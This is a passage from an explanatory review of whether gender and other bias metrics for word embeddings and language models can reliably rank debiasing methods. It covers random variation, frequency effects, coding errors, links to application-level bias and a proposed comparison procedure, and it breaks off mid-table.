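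They did not rank any debiasing methods, and a score that is stable for most words could still vary too much to separate two similar methods. Whether random variation affects two methods alike depends on how the methods work. Hard and soft debiasing can start from the same finished embedding, so an unusual training run affects both. GN-GloVe and gender-swapping require new training runs, each with its own random variation. If σP and σQ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the difference is

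√(σP² + σQ² − 2ρσPσQ)

Suppose one method is truly better by 0.10 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.045, and about 1% of comparisons rank the methods in the wrong order. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.141, and 24% of comparisons rank them in the wrong order.

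*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) is unusual in training the methods it compares more than once. It trained ten embeddings with its own method, BIRM, and ten with CDS, which swaps gendered words in the training text, and reported the lowest, median and highest RIPA score for each test word. Neither method consistently removed more gender bias from individual words, although CDS produced the least gendered vectors slightly more often. With only one training run per method, either could have appeared better on some of these words.

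### When words are missing from a list

An embedding has no vector for a word that was absent or too rare in its training text. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, simulated such missing words by scoring embeddings with random parts of a word list. They started with a few words, added more until the list was complete, and repeated this 100 times. They then plotted the lowest and highest scores at each list length, forming a band they call a silhouette. A narrow band means the score hardly depends on which words are available.

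They applied the analysis to WEAT, RNSB and the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), using two embeddings: GloVe, which they assumed to be biased, and ConceptNet Numberbatch, which its makers had debiased. They calculated two scores from the bands, robustness and accuracy. Robustness is 1 if missing words make no difference. Accuracy is above 0.5 if the metric rates GloVe as more biased on average, and below 0.5 if it rates Numberbatch as more biased. The accuracy scores below come from varying the words for the social groups. Varying the other lists gave similar results.

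| Metric | Ethnicity | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| RNSB | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| WEAT | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

This is close to a test of ranking, because it checks whether each metric puts two embeddings in the expected order. WEAT and RNSB do so for all three types of bias, although often by a small margin. The ECT does so for ethnicity and religion but narrowly reverses the order for gender. Its scores may have been misread, however, because Spliethöver and Wachsmuth describe the ECT as a directional measure that runs from −1 to 1, whereas in Dev and Phillips's definition 1 means the least bias. If Spliethöver and Wachsmuth did not convert the scores, the ECT's order was correct for gender and wrong for ethnicity and religion. In either case, the order is wrong for at least one type of bias.

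The test is also limited to one pair of embeddings, which differ in training program and text as well as in debiasing. Nobody knows their true levels of bias, and reversing the expected order is strong evidence against a metric only if that order is correct.

Missing words can affect a metric much more on one embedding than on another. When the sentiment words for the ethnicity test varied, RNSB had a robustness of 0.59 on GloVe and 1.00 on Numberbatch. Part of the reason may be that RNSB scores on Numberbatch were close to zero, which left them little room to vary. WEAT's robustness differed less between the two embeddings. When the occupation words for its gender test varied, it was 0.95 on GloVe and 0.88 on Numberbatch.

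Spliethöver and Wachsmuth removed any word missing from either embedding, so both were scored on the same list. A researcher who drops missing words separately for each embedding compares scores based on different word lists. This is unlikely to affect a comparison of hard and soft debiasing on the same embedding, because both methods leave the vocabulary unchanged. The risk is greater when one method trains new vectors on altered text.

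### Bias scores from shuffled text

Word frequency can produce a gender lean even when the text contains no gender associations. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, put all the words of English Wikipedia in random order and trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserves how often each word appears but makes its neighbours random, so no word should lean towards either gender. When they averaged the results of five such runs, frequent words still leaned male in both types of embedding, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

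The probable cause is that embeddings tend to place frequent words near each other. "He" appears 11.8 million times in the original text and "she" 3.5 million times, so other frequent words end up closer to "he". The researchers also tested a measure that uses word counts instead of vectors:

log (P(x | A) / P(x | B))

Here P(x | A) and P(x | B) are the probabilities of finding word x near the female and male words, respectively. This measure showed a slight male lean throughout, with no clear dependence on frequency. It can't replace WEAT for evaluating hard debiasing, though, because it is computed from the text and hard debiasing changes only the vectors.

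In a related experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, randomly removed sentences containing "he" until the word appeared only 10,000 times, which barely changed the frequency of "she". In GloVe, "war" and "battle" then leaned more female than "hostess". In fastText, every group of words, from rare to frequent, leaned female. The ranking of words by bias can therefore depend on how often a pronoun appears, even if its contexts stay much the same.

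Both experiments compared words rather than debiasing methods. Two methods applied to the same trained embedding start with the same distortion, which should limit its effect on their ranking. But they may remove different amounts of it. For example, Double-Hard Debias removes a direction linked to word frequency, which ordinary hard debiasing is not designed to do.

Methods that alter the training text can change how much word frequency distorts bias scores. If a program swapped "he" and "she" throughout Wikipedia with probability one half, each would appear about 7.7 million times. Some of the improvement in a bias score could then come from the smaller frequency gap rather than from weaker stereotypes. WEAT is partly protected because a frequency-dependent lean toward one gender largely cancels out if its two groups of target words are about equally frequent. Direct Bias and SAME are not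 protected, because they count a shared lean as bias.

### Coding errors and design choices

The clearest evidence on implementation comes from language models such as BERT. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) repeated earlier bias tests that adapt WEAT to these models. Three of the adaptations use cosine similarity. S-SEAT places each word in simple sentences such as "This is a termite" and compares the sentence vectors, while w-SEAT compares the vectors of the words themselves. CEAT uses thousands of real sentences from Reddit and combines their effect sizes.

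They discovered that the original code for s-SEAT extracted the wrong vectors from a model called ELMo. It used vectors for characters instead of vectors for words. The developers of w-SEAT had built on this code and inherited the mistake. The table compares the published effect sizes for ELMo with the new ones:

| Test | Version | s-SEAT | w-SEAT | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Published | 0.42 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
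| | Repeated | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| European American and African American names | Published | −0.38 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| | Repeated | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Career and family | Published | −0.38 | −0.10 | 1.31 |
| | Repeated | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

Correcting a coding error shrank the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the career and family test from 1.69 to 0.05, so the error explained almost all of the apparent disagreement between methods. Other disagreements remained. Across eight bias tests, the correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 for ELMo, but from −0.44 to 0.62 for BERT.

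The error affected ELMo and not BERT, so it could reverse their order. In the published w-SEAT results for career and family, BERT scored 0.67 and ELMo −0.10. In the repeated test, BERT scored 0.47 and ELMo 1.41. The order also reversed on the flower test and a test of occupations, making three reversals in the five tests with published results for both models. An error in the code for one debiasing method could distort a ranking in the same way, though Husse and Spitz did not compare debiasing methods.

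Legitimate design choices also changed the scores. A fourth adaptation, LPBS, uses BERT's word probabilities instead of cosines. Its developers had simplified the word lists, partly because BERT splits rare words into pieces. With the simplified lists, Husse and Spitz obtained 0.41 on the flower test and 0.54 on the career test. With the full lists, the flower score fell to 0.09 and the career score rose to 1.00. No single correction could convert results from one version to the other. Scores also depended on whether the lists contained names or general terms such as "woman", and on whether the sentences came from templates or Reddit. No type of list or source of sentences was better for every type of bias.

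Some differences in code affect the ranking of methods only when scores from different studies are compared. With 16 target words, for example, using the sample instead of the population standard deviation in WEAT multiplies every effect size by √(15/16), or 0.968, which doesn't change the order of methods within a study. But if Dev and Phillips's score of 1.221 for hard debiasing came from the population version, the sample version would lower it to 1.182. That difference of 0.039 is almost twenty times the gap between hard debiasing and their own method, so a reader comparing scores from two papers could get the order wrong for this reason alone.

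## Does a better score mean a less biased application?

People encounter word embeddings only through the programs that use them, such as search engines and content filters. A lower bias score matters to them only if it predicts that those programs will treat people more equally. To test this, researchers train the same program with many different embeddings, measure how unequally it treats different groups, and compare the results with the embeddings' bias scores.

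### Pronouns and hate speech

The most common test of such a program is WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It contains 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, in pairs such as

- "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."
- "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients."

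The pronoun refers to the physician in both sentences. "He" fits the stereotype because, in the US labour statistics that the test uses, 38% of physicians are women, compared with 95% of secretaries. The WinoBias gap is a system's F1 score on sentences that fit a stereotype minus its F1 score on sentences that contradict one.

The physician sentences are Type 1, which means they require some understanding of the situation. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar alone shows who "him" is. In the original study, a neural system had a gap of 26.6 points on Type 1 and 13.5 on Type 2. A gap is evidence of bias, but as Zhao, Wang and colleagues note, a system without one may still be biased. Some of the stereotypes are very weak. "Salesperson" counts as a male job although 48% of salespeople are women, and "editor" counts as a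 female job although only 52% of editors are.

The other common test measures gaps in hate speech detection. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled tweets by whether they target men, women or neither, then compared a classifier's performance on tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that are flagged. If precision is low for one group, the classifier removes harmless posts about that group, and if recall is low, abuse of the group stays online.

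### What happened when WEAT changed

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research confirming that a lower bias score leads to a fairer application. Their 2020 study tested this with hundreds of trained models:

1. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on Wikipedia for coreference, and on tweets for hate speech.
2. They used dataset balancing and ATTRACT-REPEL to make the embeddings less biased, and reversed both methods to make them more biased.
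3. They computed WEAT's effect size for each embedding.
4. They trained the application on each embedding, keeping the vectors fixed, and measured the gaps in precision and recall.
5. They calculated the correlation between WEAT and each gap.

The English experiments used WEAT's three gender tests, on career, mathematics and science words. The Spanish experiments covered hate speech against women and against migrants, and needed new word lists. In the existing Spanish translation of the WEAT lists, nearly all the science and arts nouns were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie closer together, so those lists would have given misleading scores. The researchers did not test coreference in Spanish, because gender marking would reveal the answers.

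| Task | Correlation with word2vec | Correlation with fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate and negative, for precision only |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative, for precision only | Positive, for recall after dataset balancing only |

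A useful metric would correlate positively with application bias throughout. The Spanish results are the least certain because there were fewer embeddings and their WEAT scores were less evenly spread.

The overall result for English hate speech hides two opposite trends. WEAT and the recall gap rose together among embeddings altered with ATTRACT-REPEL, but one rose as the other fell among those altered with dataset balancing. The same change in WEAT can therefore accompany opposite changes in the application's recall gap, depending on the debiasing method, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses WEAT to compare methods.

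Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing and similar methods, which they expected to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications, since these methods leave most words with the same neighbours. But hard debiasing roughly halved the WinoBias gap when GN-GloVe's developers tested it. The study's negative result therefore doesn't settle how well WEAT ranks the methods that researchers most often compare.

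### Matching the metric to the task

Taisei Katô and Yusuke Miyao suspected that the metrics had been measuring different biases. Testing whether embeddings associate mathematics with men and the arts with women gives little evidence of whether they associate physicians with men and secretaries with women. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), they repeated the English experiments with words from the applications' test data.

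For WinoBias, they used its male and female occupations as target words, and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attribute words. For hate speech, they looked for words that are unusually frequent in hateful tweets, using

log₂ (P(word | hateful) / P(word))

A word scores 2 if it is four times as frequent in hateful tweets as in tweets overall. The researchers hand-picked words such as "idiot" and "stupid" from the 40 highest scorers, and chose the other lists in a similar way. They also added a second gap, between tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English.

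The table shows the rank correlations of WEAT and RNSB, the metric based on a trained classifier, with the WinoBias gaps in precision, recall and F1.

| Embedding and sentence type | WEAT, matched words | WEAT, standard lists | RNSB, matched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Type 1 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| word2vec, Type 2 | 0.90 to 0.91 | −0.16 to −0.09 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
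| fastText, Type 1 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| fastText, Type 2 | 0.88 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.17 | 0.57 to 0.58 |

Matching the words clearly matters, but the comparison changed the embeddings as well as the words. Katô and Miyao used the standard lists to score embeddings whose bias they had altered with those same lists, and the matched words to score embeddings altered with occupations. Changing how "algebra" and "poetry" relate to gender may hardly affect how a system treats physicians and secretaries. If the WinoBias gap barely varied among the first set of embeddings, no metric could have predicted it well. Scoring both sets of embeddings with both the standard and the matched words would show how much of the improvement comes from the metric's words.

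Matching did not solve the problem for hate speech, where WEAT's correlations ranged only from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because WEAT considers words in isolation, while a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. Another likely reason is that the gaps hardly changed. In their plots, the racial gap in precision covers a range of about 2.5 points, compared with about 50 points for the WinoBias gap. Random differences between training runs could easily hide a relationship in such a narrow range.

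The results still hint at a relationship. If the vectors associate men with hateful words, a classifier should flag more tweets that target men. This would raise recall by catching more real abuse, and lower precision by removing more harmless posts. Katô and Miyao expected this pattern for gender and the corresponding one for race, and concluded that the results did not fit it well. The correlations are small, but all eight for precision and recall have the expected sign. They aren't independent, so this is only weak evidence. It does suggest that F1 is a poor choice here, because the opposite effects on precision and recall largely cancel out.

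### Why a correlation of 0.9 may not be enough

The correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 come from a very wide range of embeddings. The settings that Katô and Miyao list produce 22 debiased versions, 22 deliberately over-biased ones and the original. Someone choosing a debiasing method compares only debiased embeddings, and correlations are usually weaker over a narrower range.

If the points lie around a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

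r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation over the full range and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. For r = 0.90 and a group with a quarter of the spread,

r′ = (0.90 × 0.25) / √(0.19 + 0.81 × 0.0625) = 0.225 / 0.490 = 0.46

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for SAME, the share of pairs in the right order would fall from 86% to 65%.

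The over-biased embeddings can inflate the correlation in another way. Suppose WEAT and WinoBias both rated every debiased version below the original and every over-biased one above it, but agreed on nothing else. The rank correlation would still average 0.77, even though WEAT was useless for ranking the debiased versions. If WEAT and WinoBias also agree to some extent within each half, the correlation becomes approximately

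overall correlation = 0.77 + 0.23 × correlation within each half

By this formula, the observed values of 0.83 to 0.91 imply correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 within each half, or about 60% to 70% of pairs in the right order. These estimates are rough because the halves probably overlap. For example, the mildest form of dataset balancing removes one in ten of the relevant sentences, so the resulting embedding should be close to the original.

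In Katô and Miyao's scatter plots, WEAT scores cover nearly the whole scale from −2 to 2, so some embeddings have a strongly reversed stereotype. The WinoBias F1 gap runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. Debiasing methods often score much closer together than that, as two did in Dev and Phillips's comparison. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' plots for English hate speech show a similar problem, because embeddings with widely different WEAT scores have nearly the same recall gap.

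Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee the right choice. Katô and Miyao found that embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had a WinoBias F1 gap of around 0.1. Suppose the relationship were exactly

gap = 0.1 + 0.1 × WEAT

An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 would have a gap of 0.1, while one with a score of −1 would have no gap. WEAT would rank the first higher because a score of 0 means "no bias", but the second would produce the fairer system. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias, despite the high correlations.

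### Comparing real debiasing methods

Some studies report both kinds of metric for real debiasing methods, without adding over-biased embeddings to widen the range. In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested seven debiased versions of GloVe. Their clustering test was Gonen and Goldberg's, run on the 1,000 most biased words for each gender. "Strong" hard debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". GP-GN-GloVe applies the GP-GloVe method to GN-GloVe.

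| Embedding | WEAT, career and family | Clustering accuracy | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GloVe | 1.81 | 100% | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 99.9% | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 1.76 | 88.5% | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| GP-GloVe | 1.81 | 100% | 20.0 | 8.6 |
| GP-GN-GloVe | 1.80 | 99.4% | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| Hard debiasing | 1.55 | 68.1% | 19.7 | 2.3 |
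| Strong hard debiasing | 1.55 | 68.1% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 1.53 | 59.5% | 7.7 | 0.9 |

GN-GloVe cut the Type 1 gap by more than half while its WEAT score stayed the same. Hard and strong hard debiasing have identical WEAT and clustering scores, but one leaves a Type 1 gap almost twice as large as the other's. The two methods differ only in how they treat gender-specific words, which neither test includes. Those words include the pronouns that WinoBias depends on.

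Leaving out untreated GloVe and any ties, the metrics put this many pairs of debiased embeddings in the same order as WinoBias:

| Metric | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 12 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Clustering accuracy | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The metrics agree well with the Type 2 results, mostly because of one broad difference between methods. The three versions of hard debiasing have lower WEAT scores and smaller Type 2 gaps than all four GN and GP embeddings, which accounts for 12 correct pairs on every metric. Of the remaining 8 pairs, career and family WEAT ranks 5 correctly, clustering 6, and mathematics and arts WEAT 2. The metrics can distinguish very different kinds of method but are much less reliable for similar ones. WEAT might have done better using WinoBias's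 own occupations.

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) did use the same words in its bias metric and its application test. The test sentences contain no gendered words, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." A system is biased if it does better when a stereotypically feminine adjective describes someone in a stereotypically female job. The metric is the adjectives' average similarity to female occupations minus their average similarity to male ones. RAN is the debiasing method from *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*. The results for GN-GloVe exclude that embedding's gender coordinate.

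| Embedding | Association of adjectives with female jobs | SoWinoBias gap | WinoBias gap, 2018 system | WinoBias gap, 2017 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GloVe | 0.064 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.047 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.066 | 18.3 | 2.3 | 16.1 |
| RAN | 0.040 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.017 | 22.4 | 10.0 | – |

Iterative nullspace projection has by far the weakest association but the largest SoWinoBias gap, larger even than untreated GloVe's. It also did best on Gonen and Goldberg's recovery tests, where a linear classifier recovered the original lean only 52.9% of the time. The matched metric orders the other embeddings correctly, but it ranks only three of the six pairs of debiased embeddings correctly. The coreference system also used ELMo vectors, which Dawkins did not debias and which may account for some of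 the gap.

Other studies found that large improvements in bias scores led to much smaller improvements in applications. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) reduced coreference bias more than earlier methods, but by a far smaller margin than on Gonen and Goldberg's tests. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022), the best method raised the combined MAC score for gender, race and religion from 2.374 to 2.534. In a toxicity classifier, the gender gap in error rates fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, and the gaps for race and religion rose by 0.02. The 2022 result is weaker evidence against bias metrics in general, because MAC does not measure which group a word is closer to.

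### When debiasing makes an application worse

The strongest argument for testing applications directly is that a debiasing method can do harm that doesn't show up in the vectors. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They measured the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified an occupation correctly.

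| Embedding | Gap between men and women | Accuracy at recovering gender |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GloVe | 0.091 | 86% |
| Hard debiasing | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong hard debiasing | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap about 30% larger. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the mix of words in a biography. About 95% of the words are neutral, and their slight gender associations act as noise that obscures the clear signal from words such as "she" and "Mr". Hard debiasing removes only the noise, which makes a person's gender easier to detect. Strong debiasing removes the gender component from both neutral and gendered words. Direct Bias would give both methods a perfect score because it covers only neutral words.

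Testing applications takes more work than computing a bias metric. Katô and Miyao trained 216 coreference models at about 1.25 hours each on a graphics processor, or about 270 hours in all, while computing WEAT took about two hours on ordinary processors. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that searching for the rare conditions in which WEAT predicts an application's bias may take just as much work. They recommend testing the application and call for more datasets for doing so.

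### Bias from the task

The main objection, which Schröder and colleagues raise, is that an application's bias does not come only from its embedding. In OntoNotes, the usual training data for coreference systems, over 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a copy of the training data with the genders swapped. After they had replaced names with neutral labels, the Type 1 gaps were:

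| | Original training data | With gender-swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 21.3 | 5.9 |
| Hard-debiased embedding | 7.9 | 1.1 |

Swapping genders in the training data without changing the embedding reduced the gap by 15.4 points, slightly more than the 13.4 points from debiasing the embedding alone. These reductions add up to 28.8 points, which is more than the original gap, so the gap can't be divided neatly into one part from the embedding and another from the task.

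Some gaps can arise even when a classifier treats two groups alike. Suppose it flags 90% of hateful tweets and 10% of harmless ones, whether the tweets are about men or women. If half the tweets about men are hateful, precision for men is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If a fifth of the tweets about women are hateful, precision for women is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many of each group's tweets are hateful.

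The objection matters more for ranking if the amount of bias the task adds depends on the embedding, and Dawkins's results suggest that it does. On the 2017 coreference system, RAN has the smallest gap, followed by hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. On the 2018 system, the order is reversed. The 2017 figures come from earlier papers and none of the results include a margin of error, but the increase in RAN's gap from 0.4 to 19.6 is probably too large to be chance.

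Extrinsic metrics can also give conflicting results for a single system. When Dawkins added gender-swapped training data, hard debiasing had the smallest WinoBias gap of the five embeddings (2.1) but the largest SoWinoBias gap (27.0). A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about other forms of bias, or about more ordinary text. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' study, the system with a Type 1 gap of 21.3 points lost only half a point when they swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, which usually contain other clues to the right answer.

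### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of language models also have mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some research finds weak links between a model's internal bias and its behaviour after further training, while other work finds stronger links when users only give the model instructions.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report some of the strongest correlations. Using WinoBias sentences, they measured how much more often a model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. They computed this first from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, then from the answers it wrote when prompted. In each of four models, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations.

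This shows that a model keeps much the same pattern of stereotypes, but not that the measure ranks models well. The average size of the bias across occupations gives a different picture:

| Model | From probabilities | From answers, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 3 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

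Llama 3 8B has the most bias in the first column but the second least in the other. Only four of the six pairs of models are in the same order in both columns, even though both columns use the same measure and the correlations within each model are very high.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) found almost no link between the status language models associate with surnames and their decisions about candidates. He first asked eight models how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. He then had the models assess candidates for jobs, research fellowships and other opportunities, using identical profiles with different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for prestigious schooling, but its assessments of the candidates were practically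 the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between the surname effects on the two tasks was 0.20.

With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Surnames also had little effect on any model's decisions, so there was hardly any difference between models to predict. The individual cases are more informative. Gemini's result shows that a strong association need not lead to unequal treatment when the model has relevant evidence about each candidate.

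## What would a comparison need before it could support a ranking?

A ranking of debiasing methods can be wrong because of random error, which changes the scores whenever someone repeats the measurement, or systematic error, which distorts them in the same way every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. The two errors need different remedies. Averaging WEAT over 40 embeddings instead of 10 gives a steadier score, but the effect size would still ignore a lean that all the target words share. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) adds that an unreliable metric may rest on a sound idea and need only better word lists, while an invalid one may still work for a different type of bias.

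Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas from the social sciences into research on fairness. They distinguish a construct, such as gender bias, which nobody can observe directly, from the formula that stands in for it. They divide validity into seven kinds, and treat it as a matter of degree. Applied to debiasing, the seven kinds raise these questions:

| Kind of validity | Question about a bias metric |
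|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the metric cover the whole bias at issue, such as skew as well as stereotype? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with metrics that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it also respond to something else, such as word frequency? |
| Predictive | Do its scores predict related outcomes, such as an application's errors? |
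| Hypothesis | Do its scores support well-founded expectations about bias? |
| Consequential | What happens to people if developers choose embeddings by this score? |

*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies the same list to a measure of gender bias in search rankings, so this can be done for a single metric.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent validity gives a false sense of security when a measure agrees with others that are poorly validated. For example, tools that predict reoffending from arrests will tend to agree with each other even where arrests are a poor guide to crime. Similarly, Direct Bias and SAME both fall close to zero once a method has removed the gender direction, so their agreement adds little evidence that the bias is gone.

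### The steps in order

The procedure below combines safeguards that different studies have used separately.

1. State which bias the comparison concerns, for which words and for which use. Without this, nobody can say which metrics are relevant.
2. Start every method from the same embedding. Otherwise a difference in text or vocabulary could look like an effect of debiasing. Methods that need new training should use the same text and settings.
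3. Test with target and attribute words that no method has used, because a method can score perfectly on the words it was built around.
4. Plant biases of known kind and size, and record the smallest that each metric detects. A score near zero means little if the metric would have missed a serious bias.
5. Report skew and stereotype separately, since a method can reduce one while increasing the other.
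6. Set a minimum for usefulness before looking at the results, since a method can remove bias simply by removing meaning.
7. Repeat the comparison over several training runs and calculate an interval for the difference between methods.
8. If the embedding is meant for a particular application, measure bias there too, because a low score on the vectors does not guarantee a fair system.
9. Rank one method above another only if it does better on every relevant metric.

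The choice in the first step depends partly on values. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Each side used a different definition of fairness, and no further measurement could decide between them. Of the two invented methods, P leaves a skew and Q leaves a faint stereotype, and the choice between them likewise depends on the intended use.

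### The smallest bias a metric can detect

Schröder and colleagues planted biases in 330 models, but they didn't include an unbiased control, and the spread of their planted probabilities never fell below 0.10. Their experiment therefore shows how closely scores follow fairly large biases, but not how small a bias each metric would detect.

To find that limit, the experimenter first scores embeddings without a planted bias and notes the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed. The experimenter then plants a bias and increases it until the score passes the threshold in 80% of trials.

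An invented example shows how much the result depends on the kind of bias. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and that without any planted bias their leans vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The skew score is the average lean, so its own standard deviation is 0.02 / √100 = 0.002. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 20% lie more than 0.842 above it. The smallest shared lean that the skew score detects is therefore

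(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.002 = 0.005

Similar calculations give approximate limits for other scores. In the weak stereotype, half the occupations lean male and half lean female, all by the same amount. The WEAT difference is the unstandardised version, calculated with two groups of 50 words that match the planted stereotype.

| Score | Lean shared by all 100 words | Weak stereotype in all 100 words | Lean in only five words, same direction |
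|---|---|---|---|
| Skew score | 0.005 | Never detects it | 0.10 |
| Stereotype score | Never detects it | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| SAME | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| WEAT difference | Never detects it | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Largest single lean | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.057 |

SAME detects all three kinds but isn't the most sensitive to any of them. The WEAT difference does best on the weak stereotype because the user already knew which words leaned which way. If five occupations leaned by 0.05, two and a half times the normal variation, none of these scores would reliably detect the bias. A comparison meant to rank methods should also plant two different amounts of bias and check how often each metric orders them correctly.

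In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) apply the same reasoning to linear classifiers used to detect demographic information in language models' vectors. They tested six models for information about gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned a group, the classifiers separated the groups perfectly in all 24 cases. When only 30% of the sentences did, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The models were the same in both tests, so the drop came from the test material.

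For weak signals, Hai and Li estimate the smallest detectable share of sentences that mention a group as

2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842) / (s√n)

where s is the distance between the groups in standard deviations and n is the number of test sentences. If the groups are one standard deviation apart, a test with 400 sentences detects a difference only if about a quarter of them mention a group. Halving that share takes four times as many sentences. Hai and Li recommend describing a negative result below the limit as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

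### Scores to keep separate

Like skew and stereotype scores, positive and negative scores should be kept separate, because averaging them can hide bias. This happened in a comparison by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) in *FairLangProc*, which presents a software package that gives bias datasets, metrics and debiasing methods a common interface. To demonstrate the package, they trained BERT on nine language tasks with each of eight debiasing methods, then used WEAT to measure how strongly it associated mathematics with men and the arts with women.

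Pérez-Peralta and colleagues averaged each method's nine signed scores, so biases in opposite directions cancelled out. A method called EAR scored −0.762 on one task, a strong reversed stereotype, but its average was only 0.049, the second best of the eight. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.247, which puts EAR last and slightly behind BERT without debiasing (0.244). The recommendation of EAR as a "very appealing alternative" therefore depends on this cancellation. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions would require more tests and different random states.

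The minimum usefulness required of a debiased embedding can also decide a ranking. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, GN-GloVe's analogy accuracy was 1.9 points below that of ordinary GloVe. GN-GloVe would stay in the comparison if the rule allowed a loss of two points but not if it allowed only one, so someone who sets the rule after seeing the scores can choose which method wins.

### How many training runs are enough?

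Suppose two methods, A and B, each debias the same series of embeddings, trained with different random seeds. For each embedding, the experimenter subtracts A's bias score from B's. The average difference is 0.012, so A appears to leave less bias, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% interval for the true average difference is

average difference ± t × standard deviation / √(number of runs)

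where t comes from a standard statistical table and is slightly larger for small samples.

| Runs | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
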